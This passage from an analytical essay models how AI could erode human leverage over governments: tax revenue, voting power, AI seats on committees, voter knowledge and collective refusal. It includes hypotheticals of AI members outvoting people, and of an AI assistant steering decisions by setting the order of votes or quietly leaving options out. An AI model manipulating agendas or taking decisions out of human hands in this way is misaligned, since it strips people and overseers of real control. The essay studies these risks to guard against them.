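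The history of oil states may understate the danger for two reasons. Oil states still had to recruit human soldiers and police, but AI may weaken this other check too. Oil also runs out, which gives governments such as Saudi Arabia's a reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them. A government funded by AI would not face its revenue running out in this way.

In other respects, the comparison with oil states may overstate how easily a government could replace taxes on people with revenue from AI. An oil field keeps its value whatever rivals do, but an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of competitors. If competition pushed the price of AI down to its cost, the gains would go mostly to users, leaving little excess profit to tax. AI companies can also move more easily than oil fields, so governments may have to bargain with them where an oil state could seize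 the wells.

The history of oil also suggests that who owns the income matters more than where it comes from. Private companies now receive most AI income, much as foreign companies received most oil income before the 1970s. If the pattern holds, AI will make governments less dependent on their citizens only to the extent that governments tax or own it. Until then, companies would gain more of the influence that citizens lose than governments would.

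### Whether to tax AI income

This creates a dilemma, because governments that leave AI untaxed would run short of money. Irwin and colleagues use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labor taxes can raise:

largest labor tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labor base shrinks in response to taxes. If α is 0.4 and ε is 0.5, labor taxes can raise at most 46 percent of GDP. If AI raises α to 0.9, the limit is 9.5 percent, just over a quarter of what the average OECD government now collects. The government would then have to cut spending drastically or find revenue elsewhere, while households without wages would need more help.

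The case for taxing AI is therefore strong. A state that refused to do so could raise nearly 100 percent of its tax revenue from people, which would give them strong leverage over it. But it could also have too little money to pay for hospitals or do much else for them, while companies with far larger budgets lobbied it.

Kulveit and colleagues object that under redistribution, people come to depend on the state while it stops depending on them. In the example with two tax rates, the state that taxed profits at 30 percent could pay out 60 more than the other, but it relied on people for only a fifth of its revenue. Elections may still protect the payments, but taxpayers' bargaining power would no longer help.

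A possible compromise is to give citizens the AI income as shareholders and then tax them on it. Voters who see the tax on their own statements might watch the government more closely, which is one of the effects of taxation in rentier state theory. But the tax would not restore their withdrawal loss, because dividends arrive whether or not shareholders do anything, and the state could collect the money directly from the companies if shareholders refused to pay.

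### Token taxes

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write and the unit companies use to set prices. At a 10 percent rate, an AI company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens a customer uses. The tax would apply where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue, and companies could not avoid it by moving data centers abroad. The cloud provider that runs the model would verify the token count. If it could not, the government would charge a standard rate for that type of model, as Norway does for oil.

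Proponents of token taxes want them passed while governments still have some incentive to look after their citizens. This argument seems to confuse raising money with spending it. A government that no longer needed its people would still want revenue from AI, but it would lose its reason to spend that revenue on them. Passing a token tax early would protect people only if the same law tied the proceeds to something they could defend, such as a payment written into the constitution. Even then, a later government might find a way around it.

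A better reason to act early is that AI companies will probably find it easier to block a tax once they are richer. A tax office also needs years to learn how to audit tokens. The paper lists black-box checks of token counts and standard rates for each model as unsolved problems, so for now an auditor would need access to the model's internal workings. Companies that run open models on their own computers could avoid the system altogether.

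Other objections are that a tax could drive AI companies abroad or discourage people from using a cheap technology. Irwin and colleagues respond with exemptions for small firms and a gradual start once AI profits are very large. The United States could also retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services, so Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries, such as the EU, act together. Waiting for very large profits conflicts with acting before governments lose interest, unless governments pass the law now and delay its start.

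The token tax would also be limited because it would apply only to final consumption. Exempting chatbots that one business sells to another avoids discouraging investment, but it means that a firm that replaces its accountants with AI would pay no token tax on the AI it buys. The state would lose the accountants' income tax and social contributions, although it would still tax the firm's profits and its customers' spending.

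A token tax on households affects the human share of revenue in the same way as any other consumption tax. As long as people pay it out of wages, it counts as human revenue and the state still depends on them. Once they pay it out of transfers, the state is taking back money it gave them. Taxes on AI profits therefore create a much stronger conflict between funding transfers and keeping the state dependent on citizens than the token tax designed by Irwin and colleagues does.

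### Tax offices and reserve funds

Revenue is a flow, and the share of it that comes from taxing people is an auxiliary variable, which can change as soon as wages, profits or tax rates change. One of the stocks behind it is the state's ability to collect taxes, which includes trained staff, records of who earns what, and people's habit of paying. If a state relied on AI profits for twenty years and closed its income tax offices, it could not return to taxing wages in a single budget. If the AI income then failed, the government would need its people's money immediately but might take years to collect it.

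Another stock is the state's savings. Norway's oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each resident. Suppose a state spends 100 a year, of which people supply 40 and AI companies 60, and has saved 200 from earlier AI taxes. If people stopped paying, for example in a tax strike, the fund could replace the missing 40 for five years. The human share of revenue is 40 percent with or without the fund, but without it the state would have to cut its budget or borrow within weeks.

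## Votes and other formal decision rights

A government that can pay its bills without its citizens may still have to win their votes, and skeptics of gradual disempowerment rely on this. Votes are the easiest of the five candidate forms of leverage to count, but their number gives little idea of what they achieve. A modeler can measure three different things.

| Measure | Unit | What changes it |
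|---|---|---|
| The right to vote | People | Births, deaths, migration, changes in the law |
| The chance of being decisive | Probability from 0 to 1 | The number of voters, their weights, the majority required |
| The responsiveness of policy to opinion | Change in the probability of a policy as support for it rises | Who governs, what voters know, who chooses the options |

### The right to vote

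The number of people with the right to vote is a stock. Suppose a country has 50 million voters, and each year 600,000 people turn 18, 100,000 immigrants become citizens and 500,000 voters die. The electorate grows by 200,000 a year. A law that lowered the voting age to 16 would add about 1.2 million voters at once. This calculation doesn't include AI, so the electorate would keep growing even if machines did every job.

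Other formal decision rights, such as a shareholder's vote, a seat on a jury or an official's power to refuse a permit, work the same way and last until someone changes the rules. The right to vote matters even when a vote has little effect, because people who lose it also lose their leverage under the other two measures. The right may not last, since many governments extended it partly under threat of revolt, and that threat may weaken.

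### The chance of being decisive

Political scientists measure the power of a single vote by the chance that it changes the result. *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) defines the two most common measures, the Banzhaf index and the Shapley-Shubik index.

In a committee of five that decides by majority, one member's vote changes the result only when the other four split two against two. The four can vote in 16 ways, and six of these are even splits, so the member's Banzhaf index is 6/16, or 0.375. For the Shapley-Shubik index, the members join the yes side one at a time in random order, and the third to join creates a majority. Each member is third in a fifth of the orders, so the index is 0.2.

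A party's share of the votes can differ greatly from its voting power. Suppose three parties hold 50, 49 and 1 of the 100 seats in a parliament, and a law needs 51 votes. The largest party can pass a law with either of the others, but those two cannot pass one together. The parties with 49 seats and one seat therefore have the same Banzhaf index, 0.25, while the largest party has 0.75.

The indices make different assumptions about how people vote. According to *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023), the Banzhaf index equals a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote if everyone decides independently. The Shapley-Shubik index equals that chance if all voters share the same probability of voting yes, and that probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In an electorate of a million, each voter's chance is about 1 in 1,250 under the first assumption and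 1 in a million under the second. If everyone knows that 52 percent of voters lean one way, the chance is practically zero. The million voters together still decide the election, so a modeler interested in a population's leverage should measure the power of groups of voters.

Both indices are calculated from the voting rules alone. *Voting in the European Union* notes that the Banzhaf index measures potential power and does not account for how strictly parties discipline their members. The paper adds that a voter whose vote never affects the outcome is still on the winning side half the time. Being on the winning side is therefore poor evidence of influence, as Dahl found with his chameleon senator.

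The rules also determine how easily a group can act. Coleman's power of a collectivity to act is the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a proposal. For the committee of five, it is 1/2 under majority rule but only 1/32 if the vote must be unanimous. This matters for disempowerment because a group must act to take a decision back from an AI system, and five people who can each veto a change may be unable to agree to do so. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, warned that the power given by the rules does not by itself predict behavior.

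### Whether policy follows opinion

Responsiveness is closest to what people mean by having a say. In the best-known study of it, published in 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page analyzed 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. The government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that one in five affluent Americans favored, and about 45 percent of those that four in five favored. The opinions of Americans with average incomes had almost no effect once Gilens and Page accounted for what affluent people and interest groups wanted.

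If this is right, most Americans had a vote and little influence long before AI could replace anyone. But other researchers have disputed the claim on several grounds, which *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard, 2021) reviews. One is that rich and middle-income people usually want the same things. Using Gilens's data, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups took opposite sides on only about one proposed change in ten. In those cases, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent.

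Gilens replies that getting what one wants because richer people happen to want it too is a counterfeit of democracy. His argument is the stronger one for a model of disempowerment, because agreement between the groups could end if AI income made the interests of owners and everyone else diverge. People who had relied on that agreement would then find that they had no influence of their own.

A second objection is statistical. When the opinions of two groups nearly coincide, their effects are hard to separate in a model that includes both, and the model tends to attribute influence to the group whose opinions the surveys measure more accurately. That is usually the rich, who tend to know more about politics. Elkjær and Klitgaard examined 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and found that the results depend heavily on the choice of model. The predicted probability of the most extreme result, that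 policy follows the rich and goes against the poor, was 59 percent when researchers put several income groups in one model but only 8 percent when they modeled each group separately.

Even so, the rich were better represented than the poor in about two thirds of comparisons, and the poor better than the rich in 12 percent. The rich were better represented than the middle class in about 60 percent and worse represented in about 10 percent. The gaps were no smaller in other rich democracies than in the United States, although those countries have less inequality and less private money in politics. Enns (2026) argues that a common choice of method has misled researchers and that officials respond to average voters more than most of the research implies.

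Some tilt toward the rich seems likely, but its size is uncertain, so a modeler doesn't know what starting value to give responsiveness. A decline would also be hard to detect. Gilens and Page had about 80 proposals a year, or 400 over five years, and the rich and the middle class might disagree on 40 of those. With so few cases, the middle class's share of wins has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a fall from 47 to 40 percent could easily be chance.

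### A committee with AI members

In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) look for a measure that would show the loss earlier. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. Their central concept is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle the matter. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive.

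Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also say that AI can reduce human agency by replacing the people who decide, joining the deciding group, or controlling which options the group sees.

In the committee of five, any three members can decide by majority vote, so there are 10 minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three people from five. Suppose the committee shrinks because AI takes over part of its work. With three people left, there are three minimal coalitions of two. With one person left, that person is the only minimal coalition and decides everything, and the other four have lost their votes even though no AI system has gained one.

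The results are different if AI systems take over seats and the committee stays the same size:

| AI members | Human share of seats | Average number of people in a minimal coalition | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 2.4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.8 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
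| 5 | 0% | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The human share of seats falls by 20 points at every step, and the average number of people in a coalition falls just as evenly, but the ability to decide alone passes from the people to the AI members in a single step. With two AI members, exactly one coalition is all human, so the three people can still settle anything if they agree. Replacing one more person removes that coalition and creates the first all-AI one, and from then on the AI members can decide without any person's consent. The total number of minimal coalitions (10) and each member's Banzhaf index (0.375) are the same in every row, so neither shows this change.

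In the earlier examples, by contrast, labor's share of income fell gradually as compute grew. Someone who watched only the human share of the committee could miss that a drop from 60 to 40 percent is worse than a drop from 100 to 80.

The voting rule determines where the jump occurs. If the committee needs four votes out of five, people lose the ability to decide alone once there are two AI members, and AI members gain it once there are four. With two or three AI members, each side can block the other. A supermajority rule therefore protects people from being outvoted but makes it harder for them to reverse a decision that AI members support.

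The jump can also come early if the AI members vote together, as two copies of the same model might. A pair that always votes alike wins unless all three people oppose it. If each person independently is equally likely to vote either way, the three people vote unanimously a quarter of the time, so the pair is decisive 75 percent of the time. Each person's chance of being decisive falls from 37.5 to 25 percent. With two of the five seats, the pair has three times as much power as any one person, although the count of coalitions would still show that people can decide alone.

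Human members may also approve whatever an AI system recommends. If three of the five always do so, the committee's official composition matches the first row of the table, but its decisions match the fourth. This weakens Moon and Boudreaux's recommendation that governments consider requiring a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions for matters such as military operations and critical infrastructure. If the committee has three AI members and requires at least one human vote for every decision, the AI members can no longer decide alone. But they need to persuade only one of the two people, and can choose whichever is easier to persuade.

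### One coalition that decides everything

In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. A related result in *Graph Aggregation* (2016) helps explain this. Suppose that the overlap of any two decisive groups is also decisive. In a finite committee, taking overlaps repeatedly leads to a smallest decisive group, which every decisive group contains. The rule is then an oligarchy, and if the smallest group has only one member, it is a dictatorship.

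Under majority rule, by contrast, the overlap between two decisive groups need not be decisive. In the committee of five, members 1, 2 and 3 are decisive, and so are members 3, 4 and 5, but member 3 alone is not. A committee moving toward the end state would lose such alternative groups until every decision required the same members.

A committee can have a single minimal decisive coalition and still be under full human control. If five people must be unanimous, the only decisive coalition is all five of them, and each person has a veto. The number of minimal coalitions is therefore a misleading warning sign unless one also looks at their size and composition. It may also miss a transfer of power between people, as in the example of the firm and its workers, since an oligarchy of two people is entirely human.

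The mathematics also doesn't make the end state permanent. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why it might be permanent: AI systems in control would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complex. In the committee, whether the end state lasts depends on who can change the membership. If a parliament of people can dismiss the AI members tomorrow, five AI seats are less dangerous than three that nobody can remove. A model therefore needs to include the bodies that appoint the committee as well as the committee.

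### Who chooses the options

Control over the agenda can affect a vote's outcome even when every voter is human. Suppose five people must choose between plans A, B and C. Two of them rank the plans A > B > C, two rank them B > C > A, and one ranks them C > A > B. In head-to-head votes, A beats B by three to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two, so no plan beats both of the others.

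An AI assistant that sets the order of the votes can therefore get any result. If the committee votes on B against C first and then puts the winner against A, A wins. If it starts with A against C, B wins, and if it starts with A against B, C wins. Members who anticipate this can vote differently in the first round, but an assistant that expects them to do so can choose another order and still get the plan it wants. Under every order, the committee has five human members, 10 minimal coalitions and no AI votes.

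The order matters less when most members agree. If four of the five prefer A to everything else, A wins in any order, as long as it is on the list. Leaving A off the list is a stronger form of control than choosing the order. Boudreaux calls this practically invisible, because people don't know about the options an AI system has excluded. Allowing any member to add an option would help, but a member has to think of it first, and the committee has a reason to want a short list when an AI system can generate thousands of plans.

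Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. The override rate is hard to interpret. People might rarely override a system because it is good, because they are in a hurry or because they never see a better option. The rate also stays low when the system controls which options people see, since they can choose freely among those options without overriding it.

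A more direct test would use Dahl's subtraction. The committee could have people draw up the options for a random tenth of its decisions, then compare the outcomes with those of the rest. The difference would measure how much the assistant's list steers the committee, though it would not show which outcomes were better. The test becomes less reliable as people forget how to draw up options without help.

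### What voters learn at work

Automating ordinary jobs may still affect the vote by changing what voters know. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models a society in which people learn about public policy mainly through their work. A customs officer can judge a new inspection rule, but a port expansion also affects ships' berths and rail transport, so someone who coordinates the whole port understands the expansion better than any specialist.

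In Bonomi's model, a voter's understanding of an issue depends on the field where her knowledge falls furthest short of what the issue requires, so extra expertise in one field can't replace missing knowledge of another. Two candidates compete by putting effort into designing better policies. Voters who understand policy notice improvements more reliably, which gives the candidates a stronger reason to make them. In equilibrium,

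policy quality = (average understanding)^ε

where ε, between 0 and 1, is how strongly candidates respond. The quality of public services depends on this multiplied by the economy's output, which pays for them.

In one of his examples, production needs three equally important fields, and 48 percent of workers know one field, 36 percent know two and 16 percent know all three. Suppose every issue on the ballot requires all three, so that only the last group understands any of it. AI then takes over 12 percent of all the work, and the displaced workers move into the jobs that remain. Output rises by 14 percent in either of these cases:

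- If AI does the work of people who know one field, those who know all three become 16 of every 88 workers, or 18 percent. With ε at 0.5, policy quality rises by 7 percent and public services by 21 percent.
- If AI does the work of people who know all three, only 4 of every 88 workers, or 4.5 percent, still understand the issues. Policy quality falls by 47 percent and public services by 39 percent, even though the economy is richer.

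Few ballots consist entirely of such issues, so the real effect would be smaller. But firms choose which work to automate based on how much labor it saves, and have no reason to consider what their workers will know when they vote. Bonomi shows that firms can choose to automate coordination for even a small saving when automating specialist work would leave society better off.

Myerson (2026) argues in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that AI threatens jobs people can do over the internet, while jobs that require physical presence are safer. The threatened jobs include many that guide decisions in large organizations, and the growth of a literate middle class in these jobs may have helped democracy spread in the twentieth century. AI could reverse this and let fewer people direct larger organizations. Myerson calls all current predictions about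 AI's social effects informed speculation.

Bonomi's survey evidence is modest. Dutch workers averaged 49 percent accuracy on questions about family policy, and were 1.63 percentage points more accurate when the questions were one standard deviation closer to their occupational knowledge. In a European Central Bank survey, workers scored 2.57 points higher on questions about inflation and the bank's role for each of two duties they had, supervising a team and contributing to strategy. The difference was 1.30 points between years in which the same worker reported different duties. Neither result establishes that the work caused the knowledge or tests whether candidates respond to it.

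Chatbots might make up for lost knowledge by explaining a port expansion to anyone who asks, and Bonomi leaves open whether education and public information could compensate. He also assumes that displaced workers find other jobs. If they don't, they might have more time to follow politics, but they would lose the knowledge they used to gain at work.

Knowledge also affects who benefits from government. In Bonomi's model, when candidates can aim spending at particular groups, a group with twice the understanding receives twice as much per person, because its votes respond more to spending. An informed group may then refuse to share even free and accurate advice, since other voters would compete with it for the money. This is another explanation for the tilt toward the rich in the responsiveness studies, since the rich tend to be better informed.

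### How votes lose their effect

The set of decisions that elected governments still control is a stock, like people's knowledge, which changes slowly as they change jobs or retire. Suppose a government makes 200 kinds of decision, from setting bail to approving medicines. If it hands 10 a year to AI systems and takes back two, elections will determine none of them after 25 years, even if the size of the electorate and each vote's chance of being decisive stay the same.

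That calculation is too strict because it counts every delegation as a loss. For people's agency to be meaningful, Sienicki and Sienicki require that people can shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, but not that they supervise every action. A parliament that lets software calculate pensions but could change the formula next month has lost little. A better stock would contain only the decisions that voters' representatives could still take back.

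How quickly a government takes decisions back depends on whether it still employs people who can make them. If it dismisses its medicine reviewers, it must hire and train new ones before people can do that work again. Each delegation can therefore make the next reversal harder, and Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations test whether they could restore human decision-making. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* adds a reason delegation might speed up. Public anger tends to gather around conspicuous issues with small consequences, which makes human debate look inefficient and gives institutions a reason to rely on AI instead.

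For votes to lose their effect, something beyond the automation of ordinary jobs must therefore happen, such as the delegation of public decisions, control of the agenda or a loss of understanding among voters. None of these follows automatically from a fall in wages, though a government funded by AI income may have less reason to resist them. Even when voters fully understand an election, its result has to be enforced. If a losing government refuses to leave, the outcome depends on whether officials, police and soldiers keep obeying that government.

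## The capacity to refuse together

When a government ignores an election result, its opponents need other people to stop obeying it. Similarly, workers whose employer rejects a pay claim need their coworkers to stop working. Withdrawal loss measures what the other side would lose if people stopped working, paying or obeying. That loss becomes a threat only if enough people would stop at the same time and could hold out long enough to matter. Their capacity to do so has at least five parts.

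| Part | Unit | Kind of variable | What builds it | What drains or weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to act | Share of the population that would join, given how many already have | Soft stock, since attitudes persist | Grievances, past successes | Arrests, past failures |
| Ability to hold out | Dollars of strike funds and savings, or person-days | Dollars are a stock, person-days an auxiliary variable | Union dues, saving, public benefits | Every day of a strike |
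| Organization | Members | Stock | Recruitment | Resignations, retirement, layoffs |
| Communication | People a group can reach in a day | Auxiliary variable that depends on stocks such as contact lists | New channels | Censorship, distrust |
| Refusal by police and soldiers | Probability that a unit refuses a given order | Auxiliary variable that depends on how many human personnel there are and what they believe | Ties to the crowd | Foreign troops, machines |

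### What a strike uses up

A person-day is one person off work for one day. Suppose a union with 10,000 members has $30 million in its strike fund and pays strikers $100 a day. The fund covers 300,000 person-days, enough for everyone to stay out for 30 days or for 1,000 members to stay out for 300. If the union cut strike pay to $50 a day, the same fund would cover 600,000 person-days.

A 20-day strike by all the members costs $20 million. If each member pays $50 a month in dues and all of it goes into the fund, the union needs 40 months to replace the money. But a successful strike may also attract members. If 2,000 people join, the fund refills in about 33 months. The strike will then have increased the union's membership but reduced the time it can hold out to 25 days, because the same $30 million has to support more strikers.

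Refusal can build organization quickly. After Polish shipyard workers went on strike in 1980, the Solidarity movement grew within months to 10 million members, about a third of the workforce, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. It survived a government crackdown and won partly free elections in 1989.

People can also gain leverage from a threat without carrying it out. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the unions called people to parliament, and by morning they could credibly threaten a general strike. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who studies civil resistance, says in Krugman's *Talking With Erica Chenoweth* (2025) that this persuaded the generals and others around the president that his plan would fail. Parliament had also voted against martial law that night, so the unions were not the only pressure on him.

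To combine the parts into one number, a modeler could multiply them:

expected loss = chance that people act × loss per day × days they can hold out

If a firm faces a 50 percent chance of a strike that would cost it $1 million a day for 30 days, its expected loss is $15 million. This calculation works for a union and a firm, but less well for a population and a state, because some refusals cannot be priced and counting person-days treats dockworkers and furniture makers alike. The chance that people act is the hardest term to estimate, even for a single workplace.

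### A hundred people in a square

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before she does. The threshold depends on what she expects to gain and lose by acting, so a teacher without tenure should need to see more colleagues on strike than a teacher with tenure would before joining.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least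 two others, so the riot ends with one rioter.

The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. A survey of willingness to act would find no difference between the two crowds, but a newspaper would describe one as a mob and the other as respectable citizens watching a troublemaker.

In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If 60 percent have joined, the next share is everyone with a threshold of 60 percent or less. The process stops when F(r) = r.

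The result doesn't depend on removing one carefully chosen person. Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 25 percent. By his formula, fewer than 1 percent of people ever act if the standard deviation is 10 points, but practically everyone does if it is 15. The second crowd has more very reluctant people, but also more who will act early.

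A model with a single stock of "willingness" therefore can't predict whether people will refuse together. It needs the distribution of thresholds, especially at the low end, but few people reveal their thresholds before they act. Chenoweth gives the example of East Germany, where the government fell within days of the first very large crowds. Many people had presumably opposed it for years without knowing how many others did.

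Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, object that real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. In their version, a person is likely to act once enough others have, but sometimes acts early or holds back. With a modest amount of this randomness, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 45 percent chance of joining when only one other person has, so the riot that stopped at one window would probably have continued. They found that this modest individual randomness made group outcomes more predictable, because a gap in the thresholds no longer kept everyone with a higher threshold from joining.

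Average willingness is therefore more useful in large, unpredictable populations than Granovetter's example suggests, but it can still mislead. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1, so each person is eager to act as soon as one other person does. Without randomness, nobody ever acts, because nobody will go first.

### A temporary threat and a lasting concession

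Revolts are rare, and a population's ability to threaten one comes and goes. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, use this to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote instead of keeping power and paying them more.

Suppose that during a crisis the poor could gain 40 by revolting, and that the elite can hand over at most 20 in one year. The elite could also promise 5 a year for the next ten years, which would bring the total to 70. But the elite would have no reason to keep paying once the crisis had passed, so the poor expect only the first 20 and revolt. If the elite gives the poor the vote, the poor can set taxes themselves after the crisis, so the later payments become believable and the poor don't need to revolt.

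In this argument, the threat of revolt behaves like an auxiliary variable, because it can be high one year and gone the next. Giving people the vote turns this temporary leverage into a stock that remains after the threat has passed. This helps explain why the components of human leverage can diverge. People may keep the vote long after they have lost the ability to threaten revolt, but they would have trouble winning similar new concessions.

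The events of 1848 are consistent with the theory. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, where rulers may have feared the same fate. The timing can't show whether that fear caused the reforms, since the same economic and intellectual changes reached all of these countries.

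Elites can take back the vote, though less easily than a payment. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Theory of Political Transitions* cites many military coups in Latin America that aimed to reduce redistribution. If the threat of revolt disappeared for good, so would the main deterrent to such a coup. Whether people would then keep the vote depends on things outside the theory, such as courts, habits and the beliefs of the soldiers the plotters would need.

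### The 3.5 percent rule

Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which tried to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) reported that nonviolent campaigns were almost twice as likely to succeed as violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign whose peak participation reached 3.5 percent of the population had failed. Activists adopted this "3.5% rule" as a target.

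Chenoweth advises against treating 3.5 percent participation as a tipping point, which is how a modeler might want to use it in a simulation. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) calls the rule a tendency, not a law, and notes that most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent of the population. The Harvard Kennedy School's profile of Chenoweth's work wrongly says that most did. The movements in the data also weren't aiming for that figure. Chenoweth thinks those that reached it had usually spent years building organization and support, which would have helped them whatever the size of their largest crowd.

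There are also exceptions. More than 6 percent of Bahrain's population joined the uprising that began in 2011, but the monarchy survived. In Brunei in the 1960s, about 4 percent of the population joined a failed rebellion, although it was armed. Both are small monarchies with powerful foreign allies.

The evidence for the wider claim that nonviolence works better is weaker than the claim's fame suggests. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reproduced the book's statistical models and found that in some of them the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant by itself. He also argues that historians tend to overlook small peaceful campaigns that failed, while violent failures leave more of a record. In his simulations, adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result. He concludes only that these data can't show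 that civil resistance works better than violence, not that civil resistance fails. Missing campaigns are less of a problem for the 3.5 percent rule, because historians are unlikely to overlook a campaign that brought out one person in thirty.

The effect of mobilization has also changed over time. In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Marianne Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) studied transitions to democracy between 1900 and 2019, allowing the effect of mass mobilization to vary from year to year. They found that it made a transition more likely from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, but detected no effect before or after. They also cite Chenoweth's figures, in which the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from over 65 percent in the 1990s to 34 percent after 2010.

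Chenoweth suspects that governments have learned how to resist these movements. Marianne Dahl and colleagues found that the decline in the movements' success doesn't match changes in where protests happen, what the movements are like or how much repression they face, and they doubt that any single cause explains it. A model can't treat the effect of protest size on the state as fixed, because a model calibrated on the 1990s would have predicted far more successes after 2010 than there were.

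### Strikes and protests in 2025 and 2026

American strike data show that the parts of refusal capacity can move differently in a single year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026) provides the figures for 2025, and its *271,500 workers idled during major work stoppages in 2024* (2025) provides those for 2024. Both cover stoppages of at least 1,000 workers. The membership figures are from the bureau's *Union Members — 2025* (2026).

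| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Major stoppages | 31 | 30 |
| Workers involved | 271,500 | 306,800 |
| Person-days off work | 3,364,100 | 1,496,000 |
| Average days per worker | 12.4 | 4.9 |
| Union members | 14.3 million | 14.7 million |

The number of workers on strike rose 13 percent from 2024 to 2025, but the person-days they spent on strike fell 56 percent. Much of the difference comes from who went on strike. Government workers made up about three quarters of strikers in 2025 and were out for three days on average, whereas the 38,000 manufacturing workers who went on strike in 2024 averaged 35 days.

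The official count also leaves out weekends and small stoppages. Cornell University's tracker recorded 303 stoppages in 2025, ten times the official number, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *In a cooling strike climate, healthcare heated up* reports 1.2 million strike days in health care and social assistance alone.

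Over the longer run, union organization has declined more slowly than participation in strikes. Union membership fell 17 percent, from 17.7 million in 1983 to 14.7 million in 2025, but because the workforce grew, the share of workers in unions halved, from 20.1 to 10.0 percent. The number of workers in major stoppages fell by about two-thirds over the same period, from 909,400 to 306,800, but it varied widely along the way, rising seventeenfold from 27,000 in 2020 to 458,900 in 2023. Membership changes more slowly because members accumulate over time, while the number of strikers depends on how unions use that membership in a given year.

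Protests have drawn far larger numbers. In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is about 12 million people, and organizers of demonstrations against President Trump often mention it as a goal, according to The New Arab's *Why are anti-Trump protesters talking about 'the 3.5 percent rule'?* (2026). The largest demonstrations have been the "No Kings" days:

- On June 14, 2025, between 2 and 4.8 million people took part, by the estimate of Chenoweth's team, or 0.6 to 1.4 percent of the population. Organizers put the number above 5 million.
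- In October 2025 organizers estimated 7 million, as Fortune (2026) reports.
- On March 28, 2026, organizers reported more than 8 million, about 2.3 percent of the population, according to Education International's *Educators join millions for day of mass protest against the Trump Administration* (2026).
- On October 17, 2026, estimates conflicted. San Francisco Bay Times' *Fourth Nationwide No Kings Day of Action Focused on Voter Mobilization* (2026) gives 9 million, the highest yet, while Froomkin (2026), in *A quieter No Kings Day sends protesters to the polls*, calls the day "vastly smaller" than the first three.

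If observers can't agree whether a crowd was the largest or the smallest of four, the data are too imprecise for a model with a tipping point between 2 and 4 percent. Even the careful estimate for June 2025 has an upper end more than twice its lower end.

The protests also show why person-days can't serve as a common unit. Eight million people protesting for one day adds up to more than five times the person-days of major strikes in all of 2025, but it was a Saturday, so most employers lost nothing. The protests may still have changed opinions, encouraged people to volunteer or lowered the thresholds of those who saw how many others came. Chenoweth says that a single day of protest can shift opinion and turnout, usually modestly, but distinguishes this from civil resistance, which is sustained pressure that includes strikes, boycotts and other refusals to cooperate.

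By October 2026 the organizers were trying to get the crowds to vote. One of them, Leah Greenberg, said early voting was up 51 percent on 2022 in places that held an event, compared with 32 percent nationally. Early voting might have risen more in places with active organizers even without the events, so the events may explain little of the gap.

### Police and soldiers

A government facing a large crowd needs people who will disperse it. Those people can refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that they can also stand aside while others overthrow a government that harms the population it recruits from.

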